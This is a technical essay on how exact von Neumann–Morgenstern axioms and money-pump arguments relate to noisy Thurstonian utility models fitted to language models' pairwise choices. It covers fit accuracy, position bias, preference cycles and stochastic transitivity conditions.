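# Noisy utility models and exact expected-utility axioms in language-model preferences

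## What the exact theorems require and what a noisy model describes

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. It concerns an agent's preferences among options, mainly lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and an agent that ranks lotteries this way prefers the one with the larger sum. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences have this form. Economists and philosophers have since used the result widely, including in arguments that an agent whose preferences lack this form can be exploited.

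Researchers now use the same vocabulary for large language models. They show a language model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, repeat the question over many pairs, and fit a utility model to the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a mean fit accuracy of 94.4 percent across seven language models and four kinds of outcome. Fit accuracy is the share of pairs left out of the fitting for which the utility model predicts the option that the language model chose more often. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined such fits with further tests and concluded that larger language models increasingly exhibit "the hallmarks of expected utility maximizers".

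The reasoning is that the choices fit a utility model well, so the preferences behind them are coherent, so the language model is an expected-utility maximizer or is becoming one. The last step relies on theorems about exact preferences, but the first starts from noisy data.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The theorem starts with a relation, "at least as desirable as", that may or may not hold between any two options. The vNM axioms are four conditions on that relation: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states them for lotteries, and Gustafsson (2022) defends versions of the same four as requirements of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

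Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. Many of us could not say how two more people learning to read compares with two more people living to sixty. Being unable to compare options is different from being indifferent between them, and *Money-Pump Arguments* offers a way to tell the two apart. If one option is made slightly worse, an indifferent agent will prefer the other, but an agent that cannot compare them may stay undecided. A forced choice hides this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if preference means nothing more than choice, and the agent must choose, completeness holds automatically. A prompt that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer comes close to that situation.

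Transitivity requires that if B is at least as desirable as A, and C is at least as desirable as B, then C is at least as desirable as A. A car buyer might break this rule by comparing each pair on a different feature. The buyer might judge B at least as desirable as A because it is as fast, and C at least as desirable as B because it is as safe, but choose A over C because A is more beautiful.

Continuity requires that no outcome be infinitely better or worse than the others. Given a worst, a middle and a best option, some lottery between the worst and the best must be exactly as desirable as the middle one. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, accepting a small risk of death, even though they insist that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10. Preferences that matched what they say would violate continuity.

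Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third option does not change their ranking. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each option, so these preferences violate independence. No utility function can fit both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires u($1 million) to be more than half of u($3 million), and the second requires it to be less than half.

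With only the first two axioms and a finite set of options, an agent's preferences have an ordinal utility function, whose numbers show only the order of the options. Taking expectations of such numbers makes no sense. Suppose one pair of outcomes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. A coin flip over the first pair has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.5. Relabeling the top outcome 10 instead of 5 preserves the order, but now the second coin flip has the higher expected utility, 5 against 3.

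Preferences over lotteries determine how far apart the utilities of outcomes are. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1. If the traveller finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The vNM theorem states that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. That function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

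The theorem is an equivalence about a complete preference relation over all lotteries on the given outcomes. Even two outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability. Because the theorem is an equivalence, claiming that an agent has an expected-utility function means claiming that all four axioms hold throughout that infinite set.

### The money pump

Money-pump arguments try to explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms, which the theorem does not do. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. Gustafsson retells an early example from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A newly hired academic has three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and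 B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

The dean exploits this cycle. The academic starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. The academic then holds A again and has lost $60. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, raise the same worry about language models that act for other people. If a model's choices cycle, a counterparty could drain money from whoever delegated the decision.

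But the cycle leads to a loss only if the academic is willing to pay something for each preferred contract, a premise Gustafsson states, and treats every offer as if it were the only one. An academic who knows the dean's whole plan can avoid the loss. In a simpler version, only the last swap costs money, and A− is contract A minus the fee. At the last offer, the academic would give up B for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it means keeping C, which the academic prefers. So the academic would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between C and A, and the academic takes C and pays nothing.

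*Money-Pump Arguments* repairs the pump by having the dean ask for the money first. The dean starts by offering A− in place of A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if the academic also refuses that, C for A. The academic again reasons backward, which blocked the first pump but makes this one work. At the last offer, the academic would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, so the academic takes A−, paying for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

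This version still needs several premises about how the agent trades. The agent knows the full sequence of offers in advance, and its preferences stay the same throughout. It bases each choice only on what can still happen, and it trusts that its later choices will be rational, at least as long as it has made no irrational ones. Gustafsson also relies heavily on the principle that if a set of preferences would force an agent to behave irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He needs this principle because he does not assume that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. The conclusion is about what rationality requires, and predicting that a particular agent will lose money would require separate evidence. The arguments for the other axioms need more premises, and for continuity Gustafsson finds only what he describes as "almost a money-pump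 argument".

### From preferences to choice probabilities

Everything so far assumes that an agent has one settled answer to each question. But in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples gives different answers on different occasions. A language model's answer can also change when a researcher repeats a question or swaps the order of the options, so Mazeika and colleagues record how often the model chose x over y for each pair.

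The data are then probabilities rather than preferences. A complete preference relation allows only three verdicts on a pair (the agent prefers one option, prefers the other, or is indifferent), while a choice probability can be any number from 0 to 1. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes economists making the same substitution, from a relation between options i and j to a number ρ(i, j). A researcher can convert the probabilities back into a relation by keeping only the majority choice, the option that the agent picks in more than half of repeated queries, but 51 percent and 99 percent then become the same verdict. A probability of one half could reflect indifference, an inability to compare, or a habit of picking whichever option comes first, which averages out to 50 percent when the researcher shows both orders equally often.

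A random utility model explains such probabilities by letting utility itself vary. At every choice each option's utility takes a fresh random value, and the agent picks the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then the probability that x's draw exceeds y's. Thurstone's version assumes normal distributions. Each option has a mean μ, which fixes its place on the scale, and a variance σ², which fixes how much its utility fluctuates. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², and so

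P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose option x has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and option y has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, the ratio is 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that the agent will choose x in about 69 of 100 queries. Halving both standard deviations raises the figure to about 84. As they shrink toward zero, the agent nearly always chooses x, so a deterministic preference is a limiting case of the model.

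Thurstone recognized that treating the draws as independent, an assumption unrelated to the independence axiom, is a simplification. His general law includes a correlation between the two fluctuations. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting samples, while a contrast between them can push the ratings apart. He thought it safe to set the correlation to zero for complicated items such as handwriting, and Mazeika and colleagues make the same assumption for outcomes described in text.

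Part of the randomness in a language model's answers comes from how it generates text. The model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is exactly a random utility model, because adding Gumbel-distributed noise to each score and choosing the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities. The model's temperature setting fixes the size of the noise. For any single question, the random utility form therefore follows from the sampling rule and is not evidence of a preference. Because the scores depend on the prompt, the architecture allows a model to favor x over y in one prompt, y over z in another, and z over x in a third.

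The Thurstonian model is more demanding because it requires each outcome to keep the same mean and variance in every pair where it appears. With n outcomes, it has 2n − 2 free parameters, since the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, and it has to fit up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 500 outcomes, that means fitting up to 124,750 pairs with 998 parameters. Choices without any common order would fit badly, so a good fit is evidence that a language model's choices have some common order.

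### The gap between the fit and the theorems

A noisy utility model describes something different from what the vNM theorem requires. The theorem, in its original form, has no term for error. Its input is a relation that either holds or fails for each pair of options, and a single combination like the $1 million and $3 million choices rules out every expected-utility function. Before the theorem can be applied to a 70–30 split, someone has to decide how to interpret the split, perhaps as a firm preference with occasional slips or as a preference that really changes from one query to the next. The theorem also doesn't define a sense in which an agent that satisfies the axioms on 94 percent of occasions is nearly an expected-utility maximizer.

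Fitting the noisy model requires no axiom about lotteries. Thurstone's formula applies to handwriting as well as gambles, and it treats each gamble as just another item with a mean and a variance. The model can therefore fit the person whose choices violate independence. Suppose the means are 4 for the certain $1 million, 3 for the one-in-two chance of $3 million, 2 for the one-in-three chance of $3 million and 1 for the two-in-three chance of $1 million, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model then predicts this person's choices almost without error, even though no expected-utility function can represent them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore test the expected-utility property separately, by comparing the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes.

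Distances on the two scales also mean different things. A large gap between Thurstonian means, relative to the variances, indicates that an agent chooses one option over the other very reliably, whereas a large gap in vNM utility indicates that the agent would run a large risk to get one rather than the other. Someone offered $101 or $100 will take $101 every time, but would accept hardly any risk of ending up with nothing for the extra dollar.

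Neither the vNM theorem nor a Thurstonian model describes trade. The theorem is about a ranking of lotteries and contains no sequence of offers. Researchers collect the data for a Thurstonian fit from separate questions in which the language model holds no contract, pays no fee and faces no second offer. Showing that a preference cycle leads to a loss of $60 therefore requires further premises, such as the agent's willingness to pay and how it anticipates its own later choices.

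## Fitting a Thurstonian model to a language model's choices

Much of the recent evidence for coherent preferences in language models comes from one procedure that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025 and other researchers have since reused on newer models. It starts with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak or a ceramic coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

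### Collecting the choices and fitting the model

Each prompt describes two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asks which state of the world the language model would prefer, and tells it to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They set the temperature to 1 so that the model gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that token. If the model chooses outcome x in 16 of the 20 answers, the observed probability of choosing x is 80 percent.

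Asking about all 124,750 pairs in this way would take almost 2.5 million queries for every language model. Mazeika and colleagues instead query 8,965 pairs, about 7 percent of the total. They begin with a random set in which every outcome appears in two pairs, and fit the Thurstonian model to the answers. They then look for new pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated means and have appeared in few comparisons, query a batch of 500, refit, and repeat. They found that this gives higher accuracy than choosing pairs at random with the same number of queries.

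They test the fit on other pairs drawn at random. In each pair, the option with a probability above one half counts as the winner, and fit accuracy is the share of pairs where the observed and predicted winners match. If x won 11 of 20 answers and the fitted model gives x a 95 percent chance, the prediction counts as correct.

### Results on models from 2024 and earlier

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. All 23 had come out by the end of 2024, and GPT-4o was among the strongest. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Fit accuracy rose with MMLU score (correlation 0.76).

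In the conference version of the study, fit accuracy was 92.0 percent for GPT-4o and 50.3 percent for a baseline that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. The fitting procedure therefore doesn't produce a high score from random answers, and GPT-4o's choices have a common order that carries over to new pairs.

The study measures decisiveness by average confidence, the share of answers that go to a pair's majority choice, averaged over pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3 percent, and average confidence had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU across models. The random baseline scored 58.7 percent rather than 50, because 20 fair coin flips seldom split exactly ten to ten. Mazeika and colleagues interpret rising confidence as a form of emerging completeness. This is looser than the completeness axiom, which an agent can satisfy even if it is indifferent between every pair of options.

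They also drew random triads of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which the model chooses the first outcome over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.79 on a logarithmic scale), and the paper reports a rate below 1 percent for the largest models. But its figure for GPT-4o, a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, corresponds to about 2.5 percent. Its figure for the random baseline corresponds to 33 percent, although majority choices made by coin flip would give 25 percent. The numbers are therefore more reliable for comparing models than as exact rates.

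Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict each outcome's mean and variance. The activations came from prompts that each contained only one outcome. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices little better than chance, but for one with 70 billion it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary Thurstonian fit. Larger models therefore seem to encode something like an outcome's place in the ranking before any comparison takes place. The study's separate tests on lotteries and open-ended questions, covered in later sections, use the same utilities.

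### How stable the fitted utilities are

The researchers repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with superficial changes to the prompt. They translated it into six other languages, added typos and odd capitalization, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the question after a long software-engineering task. Each time, the new mean utilities correlated strongly with the original ones. Changing the temperature made almost no difference (correlations above 0.99), while changing the number of samples per question mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o.

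These checks are good evidence that the overall order is stable, but weaker evidence about close pairs, because a correlation over outcomes as different as asteroids and coffee mugs depends mainly on the large differences. In a long ranking, you could swap the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and the new ranking would still correlate almost perfectly with the original.

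Telling the model to play a part changes the fitted utilities much more. When Mazeika and colleagues asked for answers in the voice of particular politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports separate Thurstonian fits for seven personas of one language model, including its default assistant, over 6,000 tasks. Most of the correlations between personas were weakly positive, and none exceeded 0.51 in absolute value. A fit therefore describes a language model under a particular kind of prompt. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) raises the same concern about the method of questioning, and argues that a claim about preferences should hold across several methods before it is treated as a claim about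 the model.

### Later uses of the method

The 94.4 percent average in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* comes from 28 fits, one for each combination of model and kind of outcome. Accuracy ranged from 88.9 to 100 percent. The researchers held out 5 percent of pairs, between 459 and 701 for each kind of outcome. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they set the temperature to 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. Repeating a question then adds nothing, so in principle a pair has only three possible results: x wins in both orders, y wins in both orders, or each wins once. The noise in these fits comes almost entirely from order effects and from choices that don't match a common ranking, rather than from random sampling.

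Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios written in German. Each of 48 educational principles has three scenarios: one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. With so few scenarios, Autenrieth could ask about all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for about 74 percent of pairs and split five to five on 9.9 percent. The fitted utilities predicted 92.79 percent of the pairs, and 22 of 10,000 sampled triads were cyclic.

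Autenrieth scored the model on the same pairs used to fit it, so the 92.79 percent is not a fit accuracy in the usual sense. With 286 free parameters and more than 10,000 pairs, overfitting is probably slight. The 1,018 ties may matter more, because they have no majority choice to predict and the fit missed only 742 pairs in total. If the scoring assigned each tie a winner by a fixed rule, ties could account for most of the misses.

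Researchers also use the method to check whether further training has damaged a model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fitted a Thurstonian model to pairwise choices among a fixed set of 500 items. They report decisiveness rather than accuracy. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other, scaled to run from 0 (every P is 0.5) to 100 (every P is 0 or 1). Qwen3-14B scored 65.3 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.8, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 67.7, so size alone is a poor predictor of decisiveness. A modest amount of further training on invented documents meant to instill a new behavior lowered Qwen's score to 33.4 and Llama's to 41.6.

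All of these studies use hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Here too, more capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences.

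### What fit accuracy leaves out

Accuracy rounds every probability to a winner, which discards most of what a random utility model predicts. It therefore doesn't measure calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, options it gives a 70 percent chance win about 70 percent of the time. A fit that gave every favorite a 99 percent chance would be exactly as accurate as one with the right probabilities, provided both picked the same favorites. Calibration matters because the probabilities give distances on Thurstone's scale their meaning.

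Accuracy also gives every miss the same weight. Suppose the fitted model predicts that x will beat y 52 percent of the time, and x wins 48 percent. That miss is trivial, and another 20 queries might reverse it. If the model predicts 95 percent and x never wins, something is wrong with the assumption that x has the same utility in every comparison. GPT-4o's 8 percent of misses could be almost entirely of either kind, but the second kind would be much stronger evidence against a single ranking behind the choices.

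Test accuracy also depends on how difficult the pairs are. Mazeika and colleagues fit the model largely on close pairs but test it on random ones, which is the right way to estimate accuracy over all 124,750 pairs. But most of those pairs contain outcomes that are far apart in the ranking of 500. The average distance is 167 places, and only 4 percent of pairs have outcomes within ten places of each other.

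A language model could always follow a fixed ranking when two outcomes are more than 50 places apart and choose at random otherwise. About 19 percent of pairs fall within 50 places, and the model would go against the ranking on half of those. A fit that recovered the ranking perfectly would therefore score 90.5 percent, close to GPT-4o's result, even though the model had no preference between any outcome and its hundred nearest neighbors.

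The kind of outcome affects accuracy for the same reason. In three of the four outcome sets in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, outcomes differ in both which people or animals survive and how many. Comparing 1,000 lives with one is easy, and within a single religion, species or country, the fitted utilities followed the number saved almost perfectly (average rank correlation 0.9998). Accuracy averaged 98.6 percent for religions, where the numbers ran up to 1,000, and 92.1 percent for policy proposals, which have no numbers to compare.

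Models do less well on finer distinctions that don't involve such numbers. The experiments in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) use 100 "ladders", each a series of seven statements graded from worse to better, and compare the rungs with other statements. A higher rung should win more often. Across 16 model configurations, win rates tended to rise with the grade, but they did not put the rungs in the right order. The models' direct choices between rungs contradicted these results, so the failure did not come from disagreement with the grading.

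### Answers that depend on the order of the options

Sometimes a language model answers "A" whichever outcome comes first. Each outcome then wins the ten queries in which it comes first, and pooling the two orders gives a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this split is correct, because always choosing the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice.

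They offer three pieces of evidence:

- On pairs where a model has no clear favorite, the letter tends to be the same every time. GPT-4o usually chooses "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chooses "B", as if each had a standard placeholder.
- Across many models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted to one order.
- Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chooses the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chooses the car in both.

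A simple position bias would produce all of this too. Suppose the model does prefer x, by half a unit on Thurstone's scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference between the two draws. Without bias, x would win 69 percent of the time. If we add a pull of two units toward whichever option comes first, x wins 99 percent of the time when it comes first and 7 percent when it comes second, or 53 percent when the two orders are pooled. With 20 queries, nobody could distinguish that from indifference. Pooling would still improve the fit, because an equal pull in both directions cancels out, and a large enough change in the amount of money would still overcome the bias.

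Slightly improving one option would better distinguish the two explanations. An indifferent agent should switch as soon as one option gets slightly better, and Gustafsson uses this test to tell indifference from an inability to compare. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at $3,100 and $3,200 while preferring more money to less, it couldn't be indifferent between the car and each of those amounts without violating transitivity. The published example has only three amounts, with gaps of $2,000 and $7,000 between them, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

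Other researchers treat position as a nuisance to remove. Buchanan and Foster found that all but one of the open-weight models they tested favored the first option to some degree, and they controlled for this before estimating anything else. Wang and colleagues model position with a term separate from the utilities. They found large position biases in several language models, so they calculated preference strength from the fitted scores rather than the raw choices. Position bias could also affect the confidence results of Mazeika and colleagues, which come from the raw choices. A model that always answers "A" has an average confidence of exactly 50 percent after pooling, so part of the rise in confidence with scale could come from weaker position bias rather than a wider range of preferences.

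Pooling is still a sensible way to estimate an average ranking. But the resulting 50–50 split is not necessarily indifference in the sense of the axioms, since a model whose choice depends on the order of the options may have no fixed preference between them.

### From accuracy to cycles

Since transitivity allows no cycles at all, it would be useful to know how many a given accuracy implies. Take a true ranking in which a is above b and b is above c, and suppose that each of the three pairs departs from it independently with probability e. Only two patterns of departure produce a cycle. In one, the model reverses a and c but gets the other two pairs right, which has probability e(1 − e)². In the other, it reverses both a and b and b and c, but keeps a above c, which has probability e²(1 − e). The sum is

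e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

An error rate of 5 percent therefore makes 4.75 percent of triads cyclic, a rate of 10 percent makes 9 percent cyclic, and choosing at random makes 25 percent cyclic. At low error rates, the predicted percentage of cyclic triads is only slightly below the percentage of misordered pairs.

Actual models produce far fewer:

| Choices | Error rate e | Cycles if errors were independent, e(1 − e) | Cycles |
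|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 500 outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | 8.0% | 7.4% | about 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1, 144 scenarios (Autenrieth) | 7.2% | 6.7% | 0.22% |
| Imagined model that flips a coin within 50 places | 9.5% | 8.6% | 1.4% (calculated) |

In the imagined model, errors occur only between outcomes that are close in the ranking, and an isolated error of that kind usually doesn't create a cycle. If the model reverses a and b but places both above c, its choices still fit a ranking of b, a, c. A cycle requires either two reversals in the same triad or a reversal of the top and bottom outcomes. Both are rare when errors are concentrated near ties, because few random triads contain more than one close pair. Thurstone's model implies errors of this kind, since the chance of a reversal falls as the distance between the means grows relative to the noise. Exact ties further reduce the number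 of cycles in Autenrieth's data if a tied pair can't be part of a cycle.

A low cycle rate is therefore partly a result of testing outcomes that are spread far apart. The fit's accuracy sets only an upper limit on the rate. Every cyclic triad contains at least one pair that the fit gets wrong, so the share of cyclic triads can be at most three times the error rate. If the fit is 95 percent accurate over all pairs, the cycle rate can be anywhere from zero to 15 percent. It would be zero if the choices were perfectly transitive and the fit had merely estimated the ranking badly.

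Even a small rate of cyclic triads means many cycles, because the 500 outcomes contain 20,708,500 triads. A rate of 1 percent is about 207,000 cycles, and GPT-4o's 2.5 percent is about half a million. Some of these would disappear with more queries, because a majority of 20 answers can easily favor the wrong outcome when the true probability is near one half. Whether noise around a single ranking could explain all of them is a separate statistical question, and some direct tests on language models reject that explanation.

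## What noisy utility models imply about transitivity

Noise around a single ranking can produce some patterns of cyclic choice but not others, depending on the kind of noise. Choice theorists therefore restate transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities. There are several such conditions, and each noisy utility model satisfies some but not necessarily all of them.

### Four conditions on choice probabilities

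Let P(AB) be the probability that an agent chooses A over B when it has to pick one of them. Suppose it chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Three of the conditions then set a minimum for P(AC):

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC).
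- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of P(AB) and P(BC).

He and Natenzon use slightly stricter inequalities that exclude some exact ties, but no finite set of answers could reveal the difference.

The fourth, the triangle condition, requires P(AC) to be at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1 for any three options, in any order. The table gives the lowest value of P(AC) that each condition allows in two cases.

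| Condition | P(AB) = 0.6, P(BC) = 0.8 | P(AB) = 0.9, P(BC) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Triangle | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies both the weak condition and the triangle condition. The weak and triangle conditions don't imply each other, because each is stricter than the other in one column of the table.

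The weak condition is easy to satisfy. An agent can choose A over B and B over C 95 percent of the time, but A over C only 51 percent of the time, and still meet it. He and Natenzon compared it with the moderate condition by counting the ways each allows pairs of options to be ordered from most to least decisive. The moderate condition allows two-thirds of the orderings that the weak one allows with three options, and fewer than one in 17 with five.

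An agent that answers every question by coin flip satisfies all four conditions, because all its choice probabilities are one half. So although a violation can reveal a conflict between choices, satisfying the conditions is not evidence that the agent prefers anything.

### Equal variances give the strong condition

Thurstone described five cases of his law of comparative judgment, with increasingly simple assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, which he thought was good enough for coarse measurement, the options' utilities fluctuate independently and have the same variance. The denominator √(σx² + σy²) is then the same for every pair, so a choice probability depends only on the distance between the two means. If A's mean is above B's and B's is above C's, the distance from A to C is the sum of the other two distances, so P(AC) is at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC).

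The same argument applies to any model that adds independent noise from a single distribution to each option's utility, including the Bradley–Terry model. In that model the odds also multiply, so if the odds of choosing A over B are 3 to 1 and those of choosing B over C are 2 to 1, the odds of choosing A over C are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. He and Natenzon credit R. Duncan Luce with proving in 1959 that, if no choice probability is zero, this model holds exactly when separate answers about the three pairs formed from any three options are as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other.

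People and animals often violate the strong condition. In one experiment that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the largest 85 percent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time over the one with a different shape. Since they split 50–50 between the two equal rectangles, the strong condition would require them to pick the largest at least 85 percent of the time in both cases.

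Similar options are easier to compare, as in an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. Under the strong condition, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as reliably as over the first bicycle.

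### Unequal variances give only the moderate condition

In Thurstone's Case III, the fluctuations are still independent but each option has its own variance. Mazeika and colleagues fit this version to language models. Case III satisfies the moderate condition, by an argument that He and Natenzon take from a 1976 paper by Henry Halff.

Let d(A,B) = √(σA² + σB²), the standard deviation of the difference between A's draw and B's. These standard deviations behave like distances, in that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B:

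[d(A,B) + d(B,C)]² ≥ d(A,B)² + d(B,C)² = σA² + 2σB² + σC² ≥ σA² + σC² = d(A,C)².

Now suppose that P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, so that μA ≥ μB ≥ μC. Let m be the smaller of the ratios (μA − μB)/d(A,B) and (μB − μC)/d(B,C). Then

μA − μC = (μA − μB) + (μB − μC) ≥ m·d(A,B) + m·d(B,C) ≥ m·d(A,C).

The ratio for A and C is therefore at least m. Because Φ increases with the ratio, P(AC) is at least the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC).

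The strong condition can fail. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Thurstone's formula gives

- P(AB) = Φ(0.1/√9.01) ≈ 0.513
- P(BC) = Φ(0.3/√0.02) ≈ 0.983
- P(AC) = Φ(0.4/√9.01) ≈ 0.553.

The strong condition would require P(AC) to be at least 0.983. But A's utility fluctuates so much that the probability of choosing A over either alternative is close to 0.5, even though the agent almost always chooses B over C.

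The strong condition holds only for some random utility models, such as those in which every option has independent noise from the same distribution. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, treat it as a property of all random utility models, including Thurstone's. The violations they found in language models' choices are evidence against a Thurstonian model with equal variances, but not necessarily against one with free variances.

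The moderate condition also holds if the fluctuations are correlated, because the standard deviation of a difference still behaves like a distance. But some choices that satisfy it don't fit a model with independent fluctuations. For example, suppose a child is offered two items at a time from a set of two bicycles and two ponies, and one of each has a bell. The child always chooses the one with the bell if both are bicycles or both are ponies, but can hardly decide between any bicycle and any pony.

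If utilities fluctuate independently, a reliable choice between the bicycles means that the bicycles' noise is small compared with the gap between their means. A pony can then be nearly tied with both bicycles only if its noise is much larger than that gap, and therefore much larger than the bicycles' noise. Swapping bicycles and ponies in this argument gives the opposite result, which is a contradiction. A model with correlated fluctuations avoids it by letting the utilities of both bicycles rise and fall together. A poor fit to the independent model can therefore come from similarities between options as well as from intransitive preferences.

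### A mixture of rankings can break even the weak condition

Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied a more general model in which the agent draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and follows it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate such a mixture of rankings with a student who meets an adviser three times a week. The adviser always picks the meeting place closest to that day's classroom, which gives a different ranking each day:

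- Monday: A, then B, then C
- Wednesday: B, then C, then A
- Friday: C, then A, then B.

The adviser prefers A to B on Monday and Friday, B to C on Monday and Wednesday, and C to A on Wednesday and Friday. If the student offers each pair equally often on each of the three days, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, which violates the weak condition, even though the adviser follows a transitive ranking every day. This is the Condorcet paradox from the theory of voting, with days instead of voters.

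A mixture of rankings must still satisfy the triangle condition. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The rankings that do both have a total probability of at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1, so P(AC) can't be lower than that. The adviser's choices are exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast this with a second adviser, who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. These choices look more orderly and satisfy the weak condition. But no mixture of rankings could produce them, because any mixture that matched the first two rates would rank A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

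For up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle condition can come from a mixture of rankings. This isn't guaranteed for six or more. He and Natenzon give a six-option example that satisfies even the moderate condition but can't come from any mixture.

Thurstone's model is itself a mixture of rankings, because each set of random utilities puts the options in some order. It can't produce the adviser's majority cycle because its utilities are normally distributed. Independent draws alone don't prevent such cycles, as an example in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) shows. Suppose A's utility is always 2. B's is 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, and C's is 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 5/9, and C beats A with probability 2/3, although all three have an average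 utility of 2.

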